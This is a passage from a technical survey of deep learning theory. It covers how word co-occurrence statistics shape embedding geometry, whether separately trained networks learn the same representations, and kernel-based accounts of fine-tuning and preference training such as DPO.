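| queen | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | (0.71, −0.45) |
| man | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | (−0.71, 0.45) |
| woman | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | (−0.71, −0.45) |

The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with eigenvalue 2, separates royal words from the others, and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with eigenvalue 0.8, separates male from female words. The coordinates of "king" are therefore √2/2 ≈ 0.71 and √0.8/2 ≈ 0.45. The inner product of "king" and "queen" is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which matches the table. With only the first coordinate, the two words would have the same vector.

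A model trained from small weights learns the eigenvectors one after another, as a deep linear network does. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ emerges at time t ≈ (1/λ) ln(λ/v), where v is the initial variance along it. With v = 0.001, the distinction between royal and other words emerges at t = 3.8 and the one between male and female at t = 8.4. The derivation of this formula doesn't require uncorrelated inputs, whereas the one for deep linear networks does.

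Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional vectors. Word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies correctly, the approximate model 65.1%, and vectors calculated directly from M 66.3%. M closely approximates log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) for most pairs of words, but vectors calculated in the same way from that logarithm completed only 8.4%, because it becomes very large in magnitude for pairs that rarely occur together.

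The three strongest eigenvectors corresponded to biography, government and geography, while much weaker ones had no clear meaning. Differences such as "man" minus "woman" lay mostly along a few of the stronger eigenvectors. Adding dimensions therefore made the shared direction of such differences clearer at first, but later ones added mainly noise.

### Parallelograms from discrete attributes

In the table, king − man + woman equals queen exactly, because the four vectors form a rectangle. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that word analogies correspond to such linear relationships up to certain error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains which statistics make the relationship exact.

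In their model, each word is a list of two-valued attributes, such as male or female and singular or plural. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together, in the simplest case by 1 + s if they share its value and by 1 − s if they don't. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Each word's vector is then a constant plus a separate contribution from each attribute. Changing an attribute therefore moves every word's vector by the same amount, so the abstraction score from the previous section is 1.

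Without the logarithm, the table also has eigenvectors for products of attributes, and these distort the parallelograms. With eight attributes and s = 0.5, the 28 products of two attributes have eigenvalues half as large as those of single attributes. Analogies should therefore work in low dimensions and get worse as added dimensions include these products.

Korchinski and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia, using 19,544 analogies from 13 families. The logarithm performed better, and its accuracy levelled off in high dimensions. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which avoids the enormous values that made the plain logarithm fail in the word2vec comparison.

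### Circles and maps from continuous attributes

Months and places are related by distance rather than divided into two values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends almost entirely on the time between them. If the entries in a table of months depend only on the time between each pair, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year.

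The co-occurrence of months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. If it fell by a factor of e every three months, the wave with two cycles a year would have 58% of the amplitude of the yearly wave, and the wave with three cycles would have 42%. The two strongest coordinates are the sine and cosine of the yearly wave, so they place the months on a circle. The weaker waves bend this circle into a saddle in three dimensions.

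Historical years follow the same rule but don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. Its coordinates are again waves, and a linear probe can add them up to recover the year. In theory, the probe's squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates it uses, and experiments on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 confirmed this rate. For places, which vary in both latitude and longitude, the error should fall more slowly, and halving it should take four times as many coordinates.

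Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with word vectors and with the hidden activations of Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months lay on a circle and the years along a curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, both in this calculation and in word vectors, the text model EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B.

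The comparison with the language models is mostly visual, and some features of the text clearly interfere. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. The strongest direction in its representations of the states separated names by how many tokens they contain, and the researchers left it out. In word vectors, the two World Wars put kinks in the curve of years. The theory often gets the overall size of the shapes wrong, though not the relative sizes of the waves. This error occurs because the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

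The best causal evidence comes from changing the statistics. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, then calculated word vectors with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. Other seasonal words also carry information about this order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

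The theory attributes this robustness to the number of seasonal words. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to that number, while the months account for only 144 entries of the table, so deleting those entries hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors. A language model's training text is presumably just as redundant, so removing a few sentences about a concept might not remove its geometry.

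### Splitting trees from categories

The remaining common relation is "is a", as in "an owl is a bird". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured distances between words in WordNet, a database that uses this relation to arrange nouns in a hierarchy. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with distance. They proved that, in a symmetric tree with this property, the leading eigenvector varies only with a word's level. The strongest eigenvectors that distinguish branches then split the tree from its broadest division to its finest.

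In a simple tree of seven words, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Nava and Wyart's fitted formula gives M = 1.967e^(−1.235D) for two words D steps apart in the tree. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting 7 × 7 table is 3.47, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all the words. The second is 2.71, and its eigenvector separates plants from animals. The next two eigenvalues both equal 1.80, and their eigenvectors separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Word2vec should therefore learn the split between plants and animals before the finer splits. Saxe and colleagues derived a similar order for a network that had to predict the properties of living things, but here the order follows from word counts alone.

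To test this on many trees, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 words with reasonably clear meanings and sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting category. For each tree, they calculated the overlap between the spaces spanned by the k strongest predicted directions and the k strongest measured ones. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for random directions. They used word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B (an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B), both with 2,048 dimensions.

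Both matched the predictions substantially better than the same vectors did with the words shuffled. This is stronger evidence than the maps of the states, because it covers many categories and has a measured baseline. But it concerns the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score tokens, which are fixed for each word, rather than representations of words in context. The theory is also exact only for symmetric trees, and real categories are irregular.

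### Does the geometry exist because it is useful?

Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had proposed a different explanation for hierarchical geometry. They define a concept's direction by its effect on a model's outputs. Moving a representation in that direction should make the concept more likely and leave unrelated concepts unchanged. For example, steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal in the output but not the probability that the output is an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that distinguishes birds from other animals.

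Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern in language models. Nava and Wyart found it both in the output vectors of Gemma 2B and in vectors calculated only from their formula for co-occurrence. The pattern is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a special mechanism for hierarchies.

In the seven-word tree, the vectors are nearly perpendicular without any such mechanism. If the vector for the category "animal" is the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the difference between "bird" and this average is at about 92.5 degrees to the average. This is partly because, for any group of vectors, the differences between the members and their average add up to zero, so the inner products of those differences with the average do too. Both papers estimate concept vectors in a more complicated way, so this may not fully apply to their results, but it is a reason not to read much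 into near-perpendicular vectors.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This is convincing for word2vec, which trains only on word pairs. For language models, they infer it from similar geometry, and the two explanations are compatible because a model could acquire a direction from word statistics and then use it. A geometric test can't show whether the model uses the direction, as the failed steering in Qwen3 14B illustrates.

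### What word pairs leave out

The word "May" is the clearest example of what the theory can't explain. In word vectors it lies away from the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B it stays out of place in every layer if the prompt is only the name of the month, but the distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt is "The month of the year is May". A table of word pairs has a single row for "May" that mixes its two meanings, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model separates them.

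Pair counts also omit word order and any dependence that appears only among three or more words. "Dogs bite men" and "men bite dogs" add the same counts to the table, although they mean different things. Language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, which may be why so much of the pairwise geometry is still visible in them, but the theory doesn't cover what they learn later.

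The geometry does not explain reasoning either. If the months lie on a circle, a model could find the month five months after November by moving 150 degrees, to April. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such structure for arithmetic, but their theory predicts only where the months lie, not how later layers carry out the rotation.

Finally, a task can create geometry that no co-occurrence in the data suggests, as when Prieto and colleagues' network arranged cities as a map.

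## Do separately trained networks learn the same representation?

Separately trained networks often agree on which inputs resemble each other, especially if they learn from the same kind of data. This agreement matters for theory because a predicted kernel or concept direction is of little use if every training run produces a different one. Simon and colleagues count shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. A network's outputs don't determine its kernel, so fitting the same data is not enough to explain the agreement. In solvable models, it comes from weight decay or noise.

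### Same outputs, different similarities

In the linear network ŷ = W₂W₁x, the second layer can undo any invertible matrix Q applied to the hidden vectors, not only a stretch. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but changes the kernel, unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose the first input is a colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), the second is a shape (1 for square, −1 for circle), and a network has to reproduce both. One network multiplies the colour by 3 in its first layer and divides it by 3 in its second. Another does the same with the shape instead. The matrix Q that turns the first network into the second has 1/3 and 3 on its diagonal.

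| | Colour stretched | Shape stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector, red square | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Hidden vector, red circle | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Hidden vector, blue square | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Cosine, red square and red circle | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cosine, red square and blue square | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Both networks reproduce every input perfectly, but one represents a red square as more similar to a red circle, and the other represents it as more similar to a blue square.

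### When the function fixes the representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. Most of these solutions leave the kernel almost unconstrained. In one example, the hidden vectors of a set of items are arranged in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Choosing the smallest possible overall map W₂W₁ doesn't determine the kernel either, because it restricts only the product of the two matrices.

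The data determine the kernel if the network also minimizes either the sum of all squared weights, as weak weight decay favours, or the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. If the inputs are white, both minimizations give the same kernel. In the example with colours and shapes, they select a network that copies its input, up to rotation and overall scale, so a red square is equally similar to a red circle and a blue square. The squared weights of the copying network add up to 4, compared with 11.1 for either stretched network.

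Braun and colleagues then asked what a network might gain from such a representation. The representation affects how robust the network is to noise in its weights, because W₂ multiplies errors in W₁ and the hidden activations multiply errors in W₂. It doesn't affect accuracy on new data or robustness to noisy inputs, which depend only on the product W₂W₁. If all the weights have small, independent errors of the same variance, the resulting squared error is proportional to the total of the squared entries of W₂ plus the average squared length of the hidden vectors. This is 1.1 + 10 = 11.1 for the stretched networks and 2 + 2 = 4 for the copying network. In general, the networks most robust to weight noise are those that minimize the second sum.

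Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representations. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no effect on the output. These changes preserved the function exactly but made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication increased this sensitivity less because the errors partly averaged out.

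The solution that training reaches, and therefore its kernel, depends on the initial weights, because gradient flow conserves W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. If the initial weights are very small, this difference stays near zero, and training ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. It never reaches the network with the stretched colour, for which the first diagonal entry of the difference is 8.9.

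### A proof of agreement under stochastic gradient descent

Separately trained networks may also receive the same information in different forms. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies two deep linear networks whose inputs are different invertible linear transformations of the same data. Fixed, invertible matrices before and after each network's trainable layers stand in for the rest of a larger model.

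Their argument relies on the finite steps of stochastic gradient descent. To a first approximation, and up to a constant factor, training with learning rate η minimizes

L(θ) + η · average |∇ℓ|²

where L is the average loss and ℓ is the loss on a single example. Inserting Q and Q⁻¹ between two layers doesn't affect L, but it does affect the second term. The squared gradient of a weight matrix is the squared length of the activations entering it times the squared length of the backward signal at its output. Shrinking one tends to enlarge the other, and the best compromise fixes the kernel.

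In a two-layer network with independent modes, the compromise makes the squared size of the hidden representation along a mode proportional to mσ√q. Here q is the variance of the input along the mode, m is the factor by which the network has to multiply the input along that mode, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the correct output. With weight decay alone, the squared size is proportional to mq.

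Suppose a second network receives the colour multiplied by 4 but still has to output 1 or −1. For the colour, q rises from 1 to 16 and m falls to 1/4. The product m√q doesn't change, so under the gradient penalty the red square and the red circle are perpendicular in both networks. But mq rises to 4, so under weight decay their cosine is 0 in the first network and 0.6 in the second.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that at the minimum of the penalized loss, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. The networks can have different depths and widths, as long as they are wide enough to represent the task. The table compares this result with the conditions that Braun and colleagues studied.

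| What selects the solution | Same kernel on the same data? | Same kernel if one network's inputs are linearly transformed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the data only | No | No |
| Gradient flow | Depends on the initial weights | No |
| Smallest squared weights | Yes | No |
| Robustness to weight noise, two layers | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient penalty with noisy labels | Yes | Yes |

In a two-layer network whose outputs are all equally noisy, the conditions in the last two rows select the same kernel up to scale. With weight decay, by contrast, networks learn the same representation from identical data but different ones from transformed versions of that data, which is why Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay among the factors that make their result fail.

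The proof assumes that the label noise is independent of the inputs. Without label noise, the gradient of every example would be zero at any perfect solution, so the penalty would be the same for all of them. The result also fails if the two networks have differently scaled targets or if each receives relevant information that the other lacks. It describes the minimum of an approximate loss but doesn't show that training reaches it. The penalty is weak, so it takes a long time to have an effect, and it disappears in the limit of infinitely small steps.

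In a companion paper, *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) report that pairs of six-layer networks trained on differently transformed handwritten digits became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers. This happened in both linear and tanh networks. Large models don't behave like this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared all the layers of several pretrained models and found that similarity depended strongly on the pair of layers, even within one modality.

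### Language models and vision models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, then counted how many of these neighbours matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but on average only 16% of neighbours matched even in the closest pair of models, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

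"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggested three causes of convergence between networks: fewer representations work as the number of training tasks grows, larger models are better at finding the best one, and training favors simple solutions. Ziyin and Chuang's mechanism is different, because their networks all compute equally simple functions and need only one task to converge.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the trend came from the measurements. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares all the entries of two kernels. It is above zero even for unrelated representations, and it rises with their width. For random vectors that vary equally in all directions, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024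 and 0.8 at 4,096. The effect is smaller for real representations, which vary mostly in a few directions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, can score higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. A calibrated score is zero if the original score doesn't exceed a threshold that scores from shuffled captions rarely reach. They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' performance.

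| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the agreement is only local. They connected all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links and found that the overlap between these networks also grew with model size. Such a network consists largely of links between close neighbours, so this may be a weaker test of global structure than it appears. When they also required the distances to match, only about 6% of the original agreement remained at a tolerance they call moderate. That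 tolerance is strict, since a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 37%. With a tolerance ten times larger, 35–39% remained. The trend is more informative than these percentages, as agreement grew less with model size when the requirement was stricter.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the drop is at least partly a matter of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger set. But pairs of models with the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so models can agree at this level of detail.

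Koepke and colleagues also used ImageNet to compare how models rank the distances between inputs. When given detailed captions, six language models from different families agreed almost completely on the fine ordering within each image class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between language and vision models was highest, at 0.75, when the comparison used only the three strongest modes of each representation, and fell to 0.55 with all modes. Both kinds of model may therefore learn the same strong modes but different weak ones, although the experiment doesn't show why.

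Studies also disagree on whether better language models still become more similar to vision models. Using the Wikipedia captions, Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed the earlier trend between reasoning benchmark scores and similarity. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found a clear trend using detailed captions written by people. Similarity had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, which also affects the raw similarity scores.

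### Which condition might large models meet?

Language models agree strongly with one another, as we would expect if weight decay or gradient noise selected their representations, since they train on similar text. Developers usually train them with AdamW, which involves both. Neither proof covers agreement between language models and vision models, because a caption is not an invertible transformation of an image and the two kinds of model have different targets. Shared statistics of the data, such as which things occur together, could explain this coarser agreement without either mechanism.

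The balance between layers could distinguish weight decay from gradient noise. If two matrices affect the loss only through their product W₂W₁, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang show that every minimum of the penalized loss satisfies

η · average(G₂ᵀG₂ − G₁G₁ᵀ) = 4λ(W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ)

where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients of the two matrices on a batch and λ is the strength of weight decay. If weight decay dominates, the weights should be balanced and the right-hand bracket should be close to zero. If gradient noise dominates, the left-hand average should be. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, similarly predict that hidden vectors, weights and gradients align with one another to a degree that depends on the balance between noise and regularization.

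In a transformer, the value and output matrices of an attention head form such a product, so researchers could measure both sides during training. They would have to adapt the formula to AdamW, because the formula assumes one learning rate for all weights. Training of large models usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so neither balance may hold exactly.

A more direct test would train pairs of models on the same data, with a fixed invertible matrix inserted before the same block in one model of each pair. If gradient noise selects the representation, the kernels after that block should still match, but if weight decay selects it, they should differ. Researchers would have to calibrate the comparison with shuffled inputs. They would also have to check distances as well as neighbours, because the theories predict the whole kernel.

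## Can these models predict what fine-tuning and alignment training will do?

Solvable models can predict some local effects of fine-tuning, such as how training on one answer changes the probability of similar answers. They have not predicted how far alignment training carries over to new situations, which matters more for safety. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and developers use it to make models follow instructions and behave as intended.

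### Why fine-tuning might be lazy

A pretrained model can often nearly solve a new task, so fine-tuning has to change its outputs only a little. A small initial error makes training lazy, as a large α did in the two-weight network with output α(ab − 1). If α is 1 but the correct output is 0.01 instead of 1, the hidden activation moves only from 1 to 1.005, just as it did with α = 100. The neural tangent kernel then hardly changes from its value at the pretrained weights, so kernel regression with that kernel should give about the same result as fine-tuning.

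*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for language models. The result applies to tasks on which the pretrained model's error would shrink to zero as its width went to infinity. A suitable prompt can bring a task closer to meeting this condition by turning it into the kind of problem the model was pretrained on. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A model with a new, randomly initialized output layer can't meet the condition, because its initial error is large at any width.

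Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning itself looked lazy on only eight of them, based on thresholds the researchers set by hand. For example, they counted a task as linear if the linear approximation achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

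The prompt mattered as predicted. With 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% on film reviews, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 77.8%, against 93.2% for fine-tuning. But the theory doesn't explain all the exceptions. On two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel did poorly even though the pretrained model did much better than chance. On two related tasks, the kernel often matched fine-tuning even though the pretrained model started near chance.

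### Forcing fine-tuning to be linear

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, don't assume that the weights stay near their starting values θ₀. They add a penalty to the loss to keep them there:

(λ/2)|θ − θ₀|²

For squared error and gradient descent, the distance from θ₀ is provably at most C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ, where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. This bound never exceeds C/λ. Without the penalty, the bound is Ct, which keeps growing with t.

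The experiments again used RoBERTa-base, with LoRA, a method that trains only small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 80%. But the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation shrank much less, from 1.47 to 1.12. On film reviews, a weak penalty of λ = 0.1 reduced the distance from 2.52 to 1.59, but the gap grew from 2.79 to 3.40. The penalty is therefore better at keeping the weights close to their starting values than at making the network linear.

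Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict performance before training. They calculated the kernel on 32 training examples and took its condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest after adding a small constant to both. This took 245 seconds for the Yelp reviews, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. The table shows the results for LoRA on the first and last layers, and the range across four choices of which weights to train.

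| Task | Condition number, first and last layers | Loss on held-out data | Condition number, all four choices | Held-out loss, all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 9,490 | 0.529 | 2,320–11,618 | 0.527–0.536 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,413 | 0.392 | 451–6,792 | 0.387–0.392 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 5,899 | 0.272 | 10–5,899 | 0.270–0.273 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 4,167 | 0.260 | 39–4,167 | 0.260 |

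For the first and last layers, the condition number ranks the four tasks correctly. With the other choices of trained weights, it puts IMDb and Yelp in the wrong order. Within a task, it predicts almost nothing. On Yelp it varied a hundredfold while the loss stayed the same, and on CoLA the choice with the lowest condition number had the highest loss. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute this to a constant in the formula that should change with the number and type of trained weights.

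The theorem behind the method doesn't really explain the ranking either. It bounds the error on the training data, not on new data. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so differences in the condition number mostly reflect the largest eigenvalue, and the theorem allows a lower error, not a higher one, when that eigenvalue is larger. Four tasks of very different difficulty are also too few to show that the kernel is what matters.

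Lazy theory may be more useful as a design guide. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) uses it to study which positions in a text the training signal has to pass through. For models that read from left to right, the theory favours the last positions, because they have access to everything before them. Training through only the last 100 to 500 positions matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all the paper's tests, on models with up to eight billion weights.

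To justify the lazy approximation, Kowsher and Chen report that the weights of LLaMA-3-8B drifted by less than 0.011 on average. This is weak evidence because small changes in the weights can still change the representations substantially, as they do in wide µP networks. The success of their method is better evidence that the approximation is useful, though the last position would be a natural choice even without any theory, because it attends to the whole text.

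### How training on one answer changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the kernel for a single training step at a time, so they need a weaker assumption than laziness. The kernel may change, as long as the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. If π(y|x) is the probability of token y after prompt x, one step on the prompt x′ with the correct token y′ gives

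Δ log π(y|x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′, y′)

G is the error on the training example, calculated as the model's probability for each token minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. K is the neural tangent kernel for the scores that the model turns into probabilities, and it determines how much of the correction carries over from x′ to x. A = I − 1πᵀ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average change.

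Suppose there are two possible tokens, each with a probability of 50% after both prompts, and the learning rate η is 0.1. If K between the training prompt and itself is the identity matrix, one training step raises the correct token's probability after that prompt to 52.5%. If K between the training prompt and the other prompt is a fifth as large, the same step raises that token's probability after the other prompt to 50.5%, whether or not it is correct there.

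For whole answers, the formula sums these terms over all the tokens, and K then depends on the answers as well as the prompts. Ren and Sutherland tested its qualitative predictions on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of many other answers. Rephrased versions of the training answers became more likely at first, then less likely as the direct push from training weakened. Random strings of words became less likely throughout.

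They also found that an answer to one training question became steadily more likely as a response to a different question. They suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models make things up. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured the probabilities of such answers, not how often the models gave them.

### Why preferred answers can become less likely

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, relative to a reference model. Several groups have found that the preferred answer often becomes less likely during DPO, although the method is supposed to make it more likely.

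The kernel shows how this can happen. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small DPO step moves the weights along g₊ − g₋, so up to a common positive factor,

change in log π(preferred) = |g₊|² − g₊ · g₋

change in log π(rejected) = g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|²

The difference between the two answers' log-probabilities always grows, by |g₊ − g₋|². But the preferred answer becomes less likely if g₊ · g₋, the kernel between the two answers, is larger than |g₊|². For example, if |g₊|² = 1, |g₋|² = 4 and g₊ · g₋ = 1.5, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected one's by −2.5. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the loss, which specifies only the difference and not what should happen to each answer.

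If both answers become less likely, something else must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland show that lowering a token's probability moves most of that probability to whichever other token was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. When a training step of size η lowers one token's probability, every other token's score rises by η times that other token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table shows one such step with η = 1, applied directly to the scores.

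| Token | Before | After pushing down the unlikely rejected token | After pushing down the favourite instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| Preferred | 10% | 5.6% | 12.7% |
| Other | 6% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Rejected | 4% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Pushing down an unlikely token nearly halves the preferred token's probability, while pushing down a likely token raises that probability. This may explain why DPO works better with answers the model has just generated, since the model assigns them a higher probability than answers written by people or other models.

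The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred token. If both answers were single tokens and each score could change independently, the pushes from the two answers would cancel on all other tokens, and the preferred token would always gain. In a real model, the pushes may not cancel, because the kernel mixes tokens and the later tokens of the two answers follow different text. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a simple classifier, and they acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in a real model.

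The measurements fit the explanation. Over eight epochs of DPO, all the tracked answers became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63. That increase was larger than the one ordinary fine-tuning produced for the answers it trained on.

The analysis also led to a remedy. If pushing down unlikely answers causes the harm, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned a model on both preferred and rejected answers first. Before DPO, its responses were slightly worse than those of a normally trained model, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude 3 as the judge. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the curves are, because the theory led to an unusual intervention that worked. The method may be a poor choice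 for safety training, though. Ren and Sutherland justify it by noting that rejected answers are often reasonable, which isn't true of instructions for causing harm.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the squeezing effect with an optimizer that penalizes curvature. It attributes the effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates new training answers at every step. It derives a score meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

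### When pretraining helps a new task

Lazy theory takes the pretrained kernel as given. Predicting which kernel pretraining will produce, and whether it will suit the next task, requires a model with feature learning. Lampinen and Ganguli solved such a model for deep linear networks in 2018. They found that how much learning one task helps with another depends on each task's signal-to-noise ratio and on how well the tasks' input directions align.

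Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, extended the mean-field theory to two tasks in sequence. In their simplest case, a two-layer linear network learns a target along one input direction from unlimited data. Its kernel grows along that direction by χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1, where γ is the strength of feature learning. Researchers then freeze the representations and train only the output layer on a second linear target, using ν examples per input dimension. If α is the cosine between the two targets' directions and ν is below 1, the test loss is

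(1 − ν)[1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

Without pretraining, the loss would be 1 − ν, so pretraining never increases the loss in this case. The table gives the loss for ν = 0.5. In the last column, feature learning is so strong that the kernel keeps only the pretraining direction.

| Cosine between the tasks | No pretraining | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | Only one direction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0 |
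| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

As long as the kernel keeps some weight on every direction, the output layer can learn the rest of the new task. Once only one direction is left, the loss is 1 − α² no matter how much new data there is. Limited pretraining data can also do harm, because the network also amplifies a direction that is noise. With half as many pretraining examples as input dimensions and extremely strong feature learning, the loss on the same task typically stays at 0.5, while a network trained from scratch with 0.8 examples per dimension reaches 0.2.

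Lauditi and colleagues also solved the case in which a nonlinear network keeps learning features on the second task. Their equations closely predicted the results for a two-layer ReLU network of width 20,000, trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images and then two others. With only 200 images of the new classes, pretraining lowered the test loss at every strength of feature learning. In simulations with artificial tasks, stronger feature learning on the second task sped up early progress but made the network forget more of the first task, so an intermediate strength was best.

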